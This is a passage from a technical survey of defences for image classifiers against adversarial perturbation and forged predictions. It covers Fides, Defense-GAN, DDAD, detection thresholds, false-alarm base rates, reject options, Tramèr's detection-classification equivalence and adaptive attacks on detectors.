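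Restricting the comparison to flagged answers could raise or lower the verification model's measured accuracy. The detector catches attacks more easily when the two models agreed before the attack, and models that agree are more often right, so the verification model is probably more accurate on caught attacks than it is overall. False alarms lower its accuracy on flagged answers, because many of them come from natural disagreements, where at least one model is wrong.

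Kumar and colleagues found that the network did better on all attacked answers, including those the detector missed, than on the flagged ones. False alarms among the flagged answers could explain this. The missed attacks may also be easy to sort. If a wrong forged answer matches the verification model's class, the correct case on the first reading must be C5. Recognising C5 wouldn't help the client, because a missed attack raises no alarm and C5 wouldn't provide a class.

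### What the network could add after a false alarm

The five cases could be more useful when nobody has attacked the answer. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pictures, both models classify 640 correctly, only the service model is right on 90, only the verification model is right on 70, and both are wrong on 200. On 100 of those 200, the models choose different wrong classes. These invented numbers give the service model an accuracy of 73% and the verification model 71%, close to the accuracies of the ResNet pair on ImageNet.

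If an attacker changes all 1,000 answers, returning the verification model's class gives 710 correct results. No rule that chooses between the two received answers can do better, unless some forgeries happen to be right. Without an attack, the models disagree on 260 pictures. If the detector flags all of them and the client switches to the verification model's class, 70 results are correct. Ignoring the alarms would give 90. A network that always recognised the case correctly could choose the better model each time and get 160 right.

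The training in Fides doesn't prepare the network well for this, because it uses only forged vectors, while the client will also give the network genuine vectors that set off false alarms. On the first reading, C1 and C2 occur in training mainly when the generator fails to change the class. A provider could add genuine vectors from natural disagreements to the training set.

The input also limits what the network can learn. The cross-entropy roughly measures how far apart the answers are, but contains little information about which of them is right. The version that receives only the cross-entropy does about as well as the one that receives both vectors, so both probably learned mostly how common each case is.

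### When the client still needs the service model

If the client returns the verification model's class after every alarm, the service model may be unnecessary. The verification model runs anyway, so the service model is worth running only if it is more accurate.

For five of the six pairs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two models are almost equally accurate, so the client would lose almost no accuracy by using the verification model alone. The client would also need no detector, since an attacker who can't interfere with the enclave can't change the only answer the client uses.

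The service model is more useful on ImageNet, where the EfficientNet version correctly classifies about 76 more pictures per 1,000 than the verification model. This advantage comes entirely from pictures on which the two models disagree, and disagreement also tends to trigger the detector. If the client replaces every flagged answer with the verification model's, false alarms remove part of the advantage that justified running the service model.

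Whether enough of the advantage survives depends on how common attacks are. Let $S$ and $V$ be the accuracies of the service and verification models, $r$ the share of answers that an attacker changes, $t$ the detector's true-positive rate and $f$ the share of the service model's advantage lost to false alarms. If every missed attack gives a wrong class, and the verification model is as accurate on caught attacks as on other pictures, the client's overall accuracy is

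$$A = (1-r)\big[S - f(S-V)\big] + r\,t\,V$$

The verification model alone has accuracy $V$. For EfficientNet on ImageNet, the detector caught an estimated 75% of advanced switching attacks. If false alarms remove half the advantage ($f = 1/2$), the combined system is more accurate than the verification model alone as long as the attacker changes fewer than about 17% of the answers. For ResNet, where the detector caught an estimated 78% of these attacks, the limit is about 7%. The value of $f$ is an assumption, because Kumar and colleagues don't report how accurate each model was on the pictures that caused false alarms.

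These accuracy gaps may be larger in practice. Kumar and colleagues note that their models may not reach the accuracies reported by the networks' developers. A better-trained service model could outperform a small verification model by a wider margin. The service model would then be more useful, but the two models would also disagree more often.

### Cleaning the picture with Defense-GAN

The verification model's answer helps only if that model received a clean picture. If it didn't, the client can try to remove the perturbation and classify the result. MagNet's reformer and the prediction-matching autoencoder both do this in a single pass. The class-conditional GAN's discriminator provides a candidate for the true class without cleaning the picture. A client that suspects prediction switching would have to classify the cleaned picture somewhere else.

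Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the autoencoder with a search. They train a GAN on untouched pictures and keep its generator $G$, which turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a picture. They use a Wasserstein GAN, whose training is more stable because it measures the difference between real and synthetic pictures with a Wasserstein distance. For a new picture $x$, the defence looks for the closest picture that the generator can produce:

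$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|^2$$

The classifier then receives $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. The generator has learned to produce natural images, so it should be unable to reproduce most perturbations.

For example, suppose a generator can produce only two-pixel pictures whose pixels are equal, and the natural picture is $(0.6, 0.6)$. If an attacker changes it to $(0.7, 0.5)$, the closest picture the generator can produce is $(0.6, 0.6)$, so the defence removes the perturbation. If the attacker changes it to $(0.7, 0.7)$, the generator reproduces the perturbed picture exactly. The defence removes only the part of a perturbation that the generator can't reproduce.

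No simple formula gives the closest picture a real generator can produce, so the search uses gradient descent. It takes $L$ steps from each of $R$ random starting points and keeps the best result. With the usual settings of $L = 200$ and $R = 10$, each picture takes 2,000 steps. The number of starting points matters a great deal because a single search can get stuck at a poor match. More steps improve accuracy on untouched pictures, but accuracy on attacked pictures eventually falls because a closer match also keeps more of the perturbation.

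Samangouei and colleagues first tested an attacker without access to the classifier or the defence. The attacker trained a substitute network, starting with 150 pictures and adding synthetic ones that the real classifier had labelled, and then used FGSM on the substitute with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. On MNIST, the resulting pictures reduced the accuracy of the undefended classifiers to between 21% and 81%. Defense-GAN raised it to between 88% and 94%, compared with 46% to 76% for MagNet. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy with Defense-GAN was only 37% to 59%, but the perturbation was so strong that people also had trouble recognising the clothes. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one classifier with Defense-GAN reached 88.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 98.6% on MNIST.

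In a second test, the attacker knew the classifier, the defence and even the random starting points. Defense-GAN kept accuracy on MNIST between 92% and 99%, which is suspiciously high. Against FGSM at the same strength, one classifier scored 98.8% when the attacker knew everything and at most 93.1% when the attacker knew almost nothing. An attacker with full knowledge could have used the weaker attacker's images, so 98.8% can't be the worst case. The attack probably failed because gradients are hard to compute through hundreds of search steps.

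A client can use Defense-GAN without the service model's weights or gradients because the generator is trained only on pictures, which makes Defense-GAN easier to obtain than the prediction-matching autoencoder. The client still needs enough pictures of the right kind and must train the GAN well. Samangouei and colleagues warn that a poorly trained GAN reduces accuracy on both untouched and attacked pictures, and that $L$ and $R$ are hard to choose without knowing the attack. The distance $\|G(z^*) - x\|^2$ can also serve as a detection score, although small perturbations were hard to detect without many false alarms.

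### Cleaning only the batches that look attacked

Defense-GAN processes every picture, including those that have not been attacked. DDAD, by Zhang and colleagues, has a detector and a denoiser, a network that takes a perturbed picture and returns a cleaner one. The detector tests batches of pictures using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and the denoiser cleans only the batches that fail.

The detector measures the MMD between the incoming batch and a batch of clean reference pictures. If the MMD is below a cut-off, the classifier receives the pictures unchanged. Otherwise, the denoiser processes the whole batch first. Zhang and colleagues use batches of 100 because accuracy on clean pictures became stable only at about that size. Every picture gets a class, so the client no longer has to throw away the clean pictures in a rejected batch.

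To train the denoiser $g_\theta$, Zhang and colleagues perturb clean pictures with an existing attack and add random noise $n$. They then minimise

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(x_{\text{clean}},\, g_\theta(x_{\text{adv}} + n)\big) + 0.01\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h(g_\theta(x_{\text{adv}} + n)),\, y\big)$$

where $h$ is the classifier, $y$ the true classes and CE the cross-entropy loss. The first term makes a denoised batch statistically similar to a clean one. It can't do the job alone, because a denoiser that turned every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat could leave the batch statistics unchanged. The second term penalises such swaps. The added noise also helps, and raised accuracy under the main CIFAR-10 attack from 65.31% to 67.53%.

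### How far the risk bound reaches

The case for this denoiser rests on Zhang and colleagues' bound, which allows the error under attack to exceed the clean error by twice the total variation. A shorter argument gives a tighter result. Let $E$ be the set of pictures that the classifier gets wrong, $P$ the distribution of clean pictures and $Q$ the distribution of pictures that reach the classifier under attack. The two probabilities of $E$ can differ by no more than the total variation, so

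$$Q(E) \le P(E) + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

In the earlier example, this lowers the limit on the error under attack from 25% to 15%. This version holds for any number of classes, as long as the perturbation doesn't change what the picture shows.

The bound explains why bringing denoised pictures closer to clean ones helps, but it doesn't guarantee DDAD's accuracy. The denoiser minimises MMD as estimated from batches, and a small estimate doesn't prove that the total variation is small. On CIFAR-10, the error rises from 5.84% on clean pictures to 32.47% under the main attack, so the total variation between clean pictures and those that reach the classifier must still be at least 0.27.

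### What DDAD achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained both parts on one attack and tested them on others. The main test used PGD with many random draws of the noise at each step, so that the attacker could average out the randomness. The attacker knew the classifier, the detector and the denoiser. The table compares DDAD with two other kinds of defence. Adversarial training teaches the classifier itself on perturbed pictures, and purification cleans every picture with a generative model. For each kind, the table gives the method with the highest accuracy under attack among those tested on the same classifier:

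| Data and defence | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 87.51% | 63.38% |
| CIFAR-10, purification | 90.16% | 55.82% |
| CIFAR-10, DDAD | 94.16% | 67.53% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, purification | 70.74% | 42.15% |
| ImageNet, DDAD | 78.61% | 53.85% |

The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, on a scale from 0 to 1. DDAD's lead was much smaller with a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, where it scored 67.68% under attack and the best adversarially trained network scored 66.56%. Against another attack that approximates hard-to-compute gradients, DDAD scored 87.13%, slightly below the best purification method's 88.40%.

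Attacks did less damage when the attacker didn't have the classifier's weights. When Zhang and colleagues made PGD examples on four other networks, DDAD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 80% and 82%, even with a larger permitted change of 12/255. This test is closer to the situation of someone who alters a picture without access to the service's model.

The detector helps mainly by keeping clean pictures from being denoised. The denoiser alone scored 85.07% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 71.76% under attack. Adding the detector raised accuracy on clean pictures by 9.1 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 4.2 points, presumably because it missed some attacked batches. If every batch is either entirely clean or entirely attacked, the detector improves overall accuracy as long as the attacker perturbs less than about 68% of the batches.

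The results under attack may be too favourable. In the attack as printed, the attacker changes the pictures to increase the MMD plus 0.01 times the classification loss. A higher MMD makes a batch easier to detect, so an attacker trying to pass the test would reduce it. If the experiments followed the printed version, a better attack might push accuracy below 67.53% and 53.85%.

The ImageNet results also depend on a narrow range of cut-offs. With cut-offs from 0.020 to 0.025, accuracy in this test was 78.61% on clean pictures and 53.75% under attack. A cut-off of 0.030 reduced accuracy under attack to 0.46%, because the attacked batches raised no alarm and went straight to the classifier. Clean accuracy did not change, so checking it alone would not reveal the problem. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, accuracy under the main attack stayed the same for cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.70.

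### Mixed batches and single pictures

A real batch may contain both clean and attacked pictures, and DDAD has to treat them all alike. Zhang and colleagues measured overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the share of attacked pictures changed. The last column estimates what DDAD would score if it could recognise each picture separately and keep its accuracies of 94.16% and 67.53%:

| Attacked pictures in each batch | DDAD's accuracy | Estimate with separate decisions |
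|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.22% | 91.50% |
| 20% | 87.15% | 88.83% |
| 30% | 81.77% | 86.17% |
| 50% | 77.78% | 80.85% |
| 70% | 74.22% | 75.52% |
| 100% | 67.53% | 67.53% |

Batching lowers DDAD's score most at 30%, where it is 4.4 points below the estimate. Zhang and colleagues explain that batches with few attacked pictures often pass as clean, while batches with more go through the denoiser, which makes the classifier less accurate on the clean pictures.

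The small loss at 10% is misleading. If DDAD had denoised all those batches, its accuracy could not have exceeded about 87%, even with every attacked picture classified correctly, so most of the batches must have passed as clean. The classifier was still right on at least 65% of the attacked pictures, probably because the attacker had designed them to fool it after denoising and they worked less well without that step. An attacker who expects a batch to pass can target the unprotected classifier instead. If that attack succeeded on every attacked picture, accuracy at 10% would fall to about 85%.

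This makes DDAD unsuitable for a client that wants to check one photograph. Adding 99 clean pictures would complete the batch, but the batch would probably pass whether or not the photograph was perturbed. Zhang and colleagues suggest storing incoming pictures in a queue until there are enough, for example 50. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would fill a batch of 100 in 3.3 seconds, which is a long delay for a car, though not for a traffic survey. Zhang and colleagues also suggest using DDAD to clean a collection of pictures before training on it, where the delay doesn't matter.

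On one high-end graphics processor, DDAD handled 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in 32 seconds, or about 3 milliseconds each. Training took less than an hour on two such processors for CIFAR-10 and about ten hours on four for ImageNet. The provider would have to do this training, because training the denoiser requires gradients through the classifier and the detector uses the classifier's internal features. The provider could then give the denoiser and detector to the client, which would send the service either the original or the denoised version of each picture, using only one query per picture.

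## Setting the threshold and choosing between rejecting, re-running and re-classifying

A provider can set a detector's threshold using only clean images, as Meng and Chen did for MagNet. Whether the alarms are worth acting on depends on how common attacks are and what the client does after an alarm. The client can reject the answer, run the model again on a machine it trusts, or replace the answer with a corrected class.

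### Setting the threshold from untouched pictures

The provider sets aside pictures that it does not use to train any of the models, runs the whole system on them without an attack and records the detector's scores. For a false-positive rate of 5% with 1,000 pictures, it puts the threshold between the 50th and 51st highest scores. About 5% of new untouched pictures of the same kind will then raise an alarm, although the true rate will typically differ from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points because the sample is limited.

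With only 20 pictures, the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate is the highest score, and there is a 12% chance that the true rate is above 10%. A target of 0.1% needs about a thousand pictures, even for this crude method.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each predicted class. Its detector is a second classifier, the verifier, trained to recognise the true class of attacked pictures. The score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the first classifier's prediction. If the first classifier predicts dog and the verifier gives dog a probability of 0.15, the score is 0.85. The threshold for dog is the 95th percentile of the scores on untouched pictures that the first classifier labels as dogs. If there are fewer than 20 such pictures, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores on untouched pictures from all classes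 together.

A separate threshold for each class helps when the verifier gives genuine inputs from some classes lower confidence scores. If genuine trucks usually score 0.95 and genuine cats 0.70, most false alarms under a shared threshold would be on cats.

The average false-positive rate on new, untouched pictures was between 5.1% and 5.6% on all three test collections, even though the first classifier's accuracy ranged from 74% to 97%. The method can control false alarms even for a weak classifier, as long as the client's pictures resemble those used to set the threshold. For example, a threshold set on daylight photographs may not suit a camera used at night.

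The share of attacks a threshold will catch can't be measured on clean images alone. Zhang and colleagues chose DDAD's thresholds from results on validation data, and they explain that ImageNet needed a lower one because its attacks used smaller perturbations, which left the attacked images closer to clean ones. But a client doesn't know in advance how large an attacker's perturbation will be.

### Why most alarms can be false

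Suppose a client sends 10,000 requests and an attacker tampers with 1% of them. The detector flags 95% of attacked answers and 5% of untouched ones. It then raises 95 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are real. In general, if $r$ is the share of answers attacked, $t$ the true-positive rate and $u$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{r\,t}{r\,t + (1-r)\,u}$$

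In a test set where half the answers are attacked, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Its accuracy is 95% in both settings, so accuracy doesn't reveal the difference. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate on the client's 10,000 requests.

Accuracy on a balanced test can also make two different detectors look equally good. A detector that catches 91% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1% also scores 95%. On the 10,000 requests, it would raise 91 real alarms and 99 false ones. The client would miss four more attacks but have 396 fewer false alarms.

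Most of Fides's alarms would be false if attacks were rare. For ResNet on ImageNet, the detector caught an estimated 78% of advanced switching attacks and flagged about 20% of untouched answers. If 1% of 10,000 answers were attacked, it would raise about 78 real alarms and 1,980 false ones, or one real alarm in 26. The detector's reported accuracy of 78.87% doesn't reflect this because it comes from a balanced test, where half the answers were attacked.

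Fides also trains its detector on equal numbers of genuine and forged answers, so the detector's score assumes that half of all answers are forged. If the score $D$ is the probability that an answer is genuine under that assumption, the probability of an attack at the true rate $r$ is

$$\frac{r(1-D)}{r(1-D) + (1-r)D}$$

For $D = 0.1$ and $r = 0.01$, the probability of an attack is 8%, although the detector's score alone would give 90%. An attack is more likely than not only if $D$ is below $r$, here 0.01. This correction assumes that the score is well calibrated and that the attacker's forgeries resemble the generator's.

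A stricter threshold makes each alarm more likely to be real but misses more attacks. On CIFAR-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested PGD attackers who knew the detector, which caught 38.8% of their successful attacks at a false-positive rate of 5% and 21.5% at 1%. If 1% of 10,000 requests are attacked, the looser threshold gives about 39 real alarms and 495 false ones, while the stricter one gives about 22 and 99. The stricter threshold raises the share of alarms that are real from 7% to 18% but misses another 17 attacks.

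### Overall accuracy when the client corrects flagged answers

The earlier accuracy formula, for a client that returns the verification model's class after every alarm, extends to any kind of correction. As before, $S$ is the service model's accuracy on untouched answers, and every missed attack gives a wrong class. Let $S_u$ be the service model's accuracy on the untouched answers that the detector wrongly flags, $c_u$ the accuracy of the corrected answers after false alarms and $c_t$ their accuracy after real ones. The client's overall accuracy is then

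$$A = (1-r)\big[S - u(S_u - c_u)\big] + r\,t\,c_t$$

Suppose the service model is 94% accurate on untouched answers, and corrected answers are right 90% of the time after false alarms and 80% after real attacks. Assume for now that falsely flagged pictures are no harder than others, so $S_u$ is also 94%. Without a detector, the client gets 9,306 right answers out of 10,000, because 94% of the 9,900 untouched answers are right and all 100 attacked answers are wrong. Correction recovers 76 of the 95 attacked answers that the detector flags, but it reduces the number of right answers among the 495 false alarms from about 465 to 445. Overall accuracy therefore rises from 93.06% to 93.62%.

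If attacks are rarer, the gain shrinks while the loss stays almost the same. The two are equal when

$$r = \frac{u(S_u - c_u)}{u(S_u - c_u) + t\,c_t} = \frac{0.002}{0.762} \approx 0.26\%$$

If fewer than 0.26% of the answers are attacked, the client would get more right answers by ignoring the alarms than by correcting the answers that raise them.

The assumption about falsely flagged pictures is doubtful for Fides, where many false alarms come from natural disagreements between the models. If the service model is right on 94% of these pictures and the corrected answers are right on 90%, both must be right, and so give the same class, on at least 84% of them. But if the corrected answer is the verification model's class and the models disagree, at most one can be right on each picture, so $S_u$ and $c_u$ can't add up to more than 100%.

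Harder pictures don't necessarily make correction worse, because only the difference between $S_u$ and $c_u$ matters:

| Service model right on false alarms | Corrected answer right on false alarms | Overall accuracy with 1% attacked | Correction helps if the share attacked is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 90% | 93.6% | 0.26% |
| 60% | 30% | 92.3% | 1.9% |
| 45% | 45% | 93.8% | 0% |

The accuracies of two real models give a rough estimate of this difference. If the detector flags every natural disagreement and no other untouched answers, returning the verification model's class reduces accuracy on untouched answers by the gap between the two models' accuracies. For ResNet on CIFAR-10, the gap is 0.39 percentage points, and correction helps against advanced switching if more than about 0.4% of answers are attacked. For EfficientNet on ImageNet, the gap is 7.57 points, and correction helps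 if more than about 12% are attacked. These estimates use the detection rates derived earlier and assume that the verification model is as accurate on caught attacks as on other pictures.

### Comparing the three responses

The same example, with falsely flagged pictures no harder than others, shows what each response costs. The last two rows assume that a trusted machine runs the full service model and returns its genuine answer:

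| Response | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Extra runs of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore alarms | 9,306 | 694 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject flagged answers | 8,841 | 569 | 590 | 0 |
| Re-classify flagged answers | 9,362 | 638 | 0 | 0 |
| Re-run flagged requests | 9,395 | 605 | 0 | 590 |
| Re-run every request | 9,400 | 600 | 0 | 10,000 |

Rejecting the flagged requests leaves the fewest wrong answers, but the client loses 590 answers, about 465 of which were right. If the client needs an answer to every request, re-running the flagged ones is the most accurate option short of re-running everything. It avoids 33 more errors than re-classifying does, or one for about every 18 extra runs. Re-running the other 9,410 requests as well would correct only about five more answers.

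Whether to reject or re-classify depends on how harmful a missing answer is compared with a wrong one. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) describes Chow's rule, a standard way to decide. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $c$, the client should reject when the probability of its best answer is below $1-c$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected loss of $1-p$, so rejecting is better when $1-p > c$.

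In the example, a corrected answer has an 88% chance of being right. The client should therefore reject flagged answers only if having no answer is less than about 12% as bad as having a wrong one. A photo archive might accept the corrected label, while a hospital might prefer no label to one with a 12% chance of being wrong. The client can't use the service model's top probability as $p$, because an attacker may have forged it.

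The responses also differ in delay. Rejecting adds almost none, and the re-classification network in Fides takes microseconds. Re-running takes at least the time to send the picture and classify it again. Only 5.9% of requests in the example need re-running, so the average added delay would be small, but a car that needs an immediate answer may not be able to wait.

Re-running also requires a machine the attacker doesn't control. In Fides, a client that can't find a suitable edge server can request the service from the provider, and it could do the same after an alarm. Sending the picture to a second edge server helps only if a different attacker, or none, controls it. Kumar and colleagues note that redundant computing needs more copies to give stronger guarantees, which increases computation.

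If someone perturbed the picture before the client sent it, re-running the classifier on a trusted machine will produce the same wrong class. The client then needs a new picture or a way to remove the perturbation from the old one.

### When the right class is no use

Even a perfect correction has no value if the attacker supplied the picture and is the only one who receives the answer. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, distinguish this case from one in which the attacker intercepts and changes a picture from an honest sender. An attacker who supplies the picture, perhaps from a private collection, perturbs it before submitting it.

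Miller and colleagues conclude that correcting an attacked picture is worthwhile only if both the party that supplied it and the party that will receive the answer are honest. In authentication, for example, correction is often pointless. If someone submits a doctored photograph to get into a building, the system should refuse entry and doesn't need to work out whose face the original showed.

They also argue that detecting an attack can matter more than correcting the answer, even when the sender is honest. After an alarm, a self-driving car could slow down, pull over and wait for instructions. A hospital should take a new scan instead of basing a diagnosis on a cleaned-up version of the suspicious one. An operator could block the attacker or ask a person to decide.

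The argument is weaker when most alarms are false. In the earlier example, 495 of the 590 flagged answers are untouched, so most users who would lose an answer are honest. Miller and colleagues recognise this problem for classifiers that serve both attackers and legitimate users, and say that the system needs a sufficiently low false-positive rate. In addition, the Fides client supplies its own photograph and receives the answer, so it usually does benefit from a correct class.

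### Why a good detector implies a good classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that one can turn a detector that withstands perturbations up to size $\varepsilon$ into a classifier that withstands perturbations up to $\varepsilon/2$. Rejecting an attacked picture is therefore closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems. The classifier would take far too long to run, but the result still helps researchers check published claims about detectors.

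In the proof, a detector either returns a class or rejects the picture. It is robust on a picture $x$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every other picture within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Rejecting $x$ itself counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything is not robust.

Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to $\hat x$. The new classifier works as follows:

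1. It runs the detector on $\hat x$ and returns the class if the detector accepts the picture.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches every picture within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts.
3. It returns the class that the detector gives to the picture it finds. If it finds none, it guesses.

If the detector is robust on $x$, the search always succeeds, because $x$ is itself within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search might find another picture $x'$ instead, but by the triangle inequality

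$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

A robust detector gives the right class to every picture it accepts within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the classifier answers correctly whichever of these pictures it finds.

An example with images as points on a line shows why the distance halves. Suppose a cat is at 0 and $\varepsilon$ is 8. The detector accepts positions from −1 to 1 as cats, rejects everything else up to a distance of 8, and accepts positions beyond that as dogs. If the attacker moves the cat to 4, the classifier searches from 0 to 8 and can find only cats. If the attacker moves it to 5, the classifier searches from 1 to 9 and might find a dog.

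Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two wrong bits but correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture can change by up to 4 steps in either direction, the search must consider about $10^{2931}$ pictures. Optimisation could replace this exhaustive search, but Tramèr notes that the problem is intractable for a deep neural network.

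He also proves the converse. Given a classifier that withstands perturbations up to $\varepsilon/2$, a detector can reject any picture within $\varepsilon/2$ of one that the classifier labels differently. This detector withstands perturbations up to $\varepsilon$, but it also rejects untouched pictures near a class boundary. Its accuracy on untouched pictures therefore falls to the original classifier's accuracy under attack, whereas the first construction loses none.

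### Checking published detection claims

Tramèr argues that the evidence points to a shortage of data, rather than computation, as what limits robust classification. Adversarial training, for example, can reach 100% accuracy on perturbed CIFAR-10 training pictures but does much worse on new ones. His construction turns a detector into a classifier using no training data beyond what the detector used, so a robust classifier built this way would be surprising even if it were impractical. If a detector implies a classifier far better than any known, its developers have either made a major advance in classification or overestimated their detector.

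To compare detectors with classifiers, Tramèr adds up the detector's false-positive rate, the share of attacks it misses and the classifier's error on clean images. The robust error can't exceed this sum if no attack could be stronger than those tested. One CIFAR-10 detector had a false-positive rate of 20%, missed at most 19% of attacks and had a clean error of 5%, which amounts to a claimed robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier he knew of reached 10% robust accuracy at half the perturbation size.

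He examined 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best available. A CIFAR-10 detector that Miller and colleagues published in 2019 implied a robust accuracy of at least 75%, compared with 30% for the best classifier. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the detector, which probably explains the gap. Defences with proven robustness fit the theory much better. One such detector had a proven robust accuracy of 37% for changes of up to 8/255, close to the 39% that one such classifier had for changes of up to 4/255.

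The 2026 verifier passes this check. On CIFAR-10, its false-positive rate was 5.6%, it missed 57.2% of successful PGD attacks, and the classifier's clean error was 7.0%. These add up to 69.8%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least about 30% for changes of up to 8/255. Tramèr gives about 79% for the best classifier at 4/255, so the verifier's reported results don't require a breakthrough. Passing the check doesn't prove that the verifier will perform as well against stronger attacks.

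The theorem doesn't limit what Fides can achieve against an attacker on the server, because the verification model receives the clean picture, while Tramèr's detector receives only the perturbed one. It also doesn't cover prediction switching, which leaves the picture unchanged. It does apply when someone perturbs the picture before the client sends it, provided that the change is measured with a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. The usual measure of sticker size doesn't satisfy it, because two small stickers in different places don't add up to one small sticker.

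### Counting rejections as losses

Tramèr's definition does not penalize a detector for rejecting a perturbed picture, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that this can make an unhelpful detector look good. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to step in, even though the car could have read the sign correctly.

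CCAT is a classifier trained to give low-confidence predictions on perturbed pictures so that it can reject them. On MNIST, it rejected only 1.82% of untouched digits, and its robust accuracy was 75.50% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel when rejections did not count as errors. But for 99.30% of the test digits, CCAT rejected at least one version with changes of no more than 0.02 per pixel.

Chen and colleagues therefore charge more for rejecting small changes than large ones. One of their loss functions, for a perturbation of size $d$, is

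$$\ell(d) = \left(1 - \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right)^k$$

With $k = 1$ and a perturbation limit of 8/255, the loss for rejecting an image is 1 if the image is unchanged, 0.75 if it was changed by 2/255 and 0 if it was changed by 8/255. The loss for a wrong class is always 1. For each image, the attacker chooses the perturbation that gives the highest loss.

They also prove how much rejection can help when there are two classes. Their construction starts with an ordinary classifier and rejects every picture that lies too close to the boundary between the classes. Suppose rejection counts as an error for perturbations up to a share $\alpha$ of the limit $\varepsilon$, and is free beyond that. If the width of the rejected band is chosen to give the best guarantee, the ordinary classifier needs to withstand perturbations only up to

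$$\varepsilon' = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

With a limit of 8/255 and no penalty for rejecting any perturbed picture, this is 4/255, half the limit, as in Tramèr's theorem. If rejecting a picture changed by up to 2/255 counts as an error, it rises to 5/255. If every rejection counts as an error, it is 8/255, and rejection gives no advantage in this guarantee.

### Learning when to abstain

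Research on classifiers that may abstain began long before adversarial examples. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs on which a mistake is likely, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. Neither is designed for prediction switching. If an attacker forges the answer to a clear, ordinary photograph of a cat, the input is neither ambiguous nor unusual, so the client needs evidence about the answer as well as the picture.

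A designer can also set the share of inputs to answer and minimise the errors among them, or set an acceptable error rate and answer as many inputs as possible. In the earlier example, rejecting flagged answers leaves the client with 94.1% of its answers and reduces the error rate from 6.9% to 6.0%. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the error-reject curve, which plots this trade-off for every threshold. For a client under attack, the curve also depends on how common attacks are.

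Recent theoretical work examines how well a system can learn to abstain while an attacker is adding inputs. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes one goal as limiting the number of abstentions without allowing any wrong answers. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, instead count both wrong answers and some abstentions as errors. Their learner receives $T$ inputs, most drawn from a fixed distribution and some chosen by an attacker. It answers or abstains on each one, then learns the true label. Every wrong answer counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the attacker didn't choose the input.

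Earlier work showed that a learner given the distribution of ordinary inputs can keep its total error to roughly the logarithm of $T$, the number of inputs. Edelman and Goel prove that without the distribution, the error can grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, even for a very simple kind of classification problem. For a million inputs, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14, though the bounds also contain constants.

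The proof divides the inputs into about $\sqrt{T}$ blocks. One block, chosen at random, contains ordinary inputs, and the attacker supplies the rest. All the blocks look alike to the learner, so each abstention has about a $1/\sqrt{T}$ chance of falling on an ordinary input and counting as an error. The proof arranges the labels so that answering is about as risky as abstaining until the learner has seen a revealing example, which some blocks never contain. Over $T$ inputs, either choice leads to a total error of around $\sqrt{T}$.

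The result suggests that it helps to have reliable knowledge of ordinary inputs, but a set of clean calibration images provides much less than the theory assumes. The logarithmic bound requires exact answers to any question about the distribution, and a naive method would need an enormous number of samples to supply them. The learner also sees the true label after every input, whereas a client that pays for classification usually doesn't.

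## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows it

Most published detection rates come from attacks designed without regard to the detector. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. A real attacker may have a copy of the detector and can discard every attempt it flags. Suppose the detector catches 95% of attacks, and variants of an attack pass or fail independently. An attacker who tries 59 variants in private then has a 95% chance of finding at least one that passes, and the client receives only that one. Real variants aren't independent, but an attacker can also search directly for inputs that the detector accepts, which works better than random trying.

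### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. An unaware attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A fully informed attacker knows everything about it, including its weights. A partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how its developers trained it, but has neither its weights nor its exact training data.

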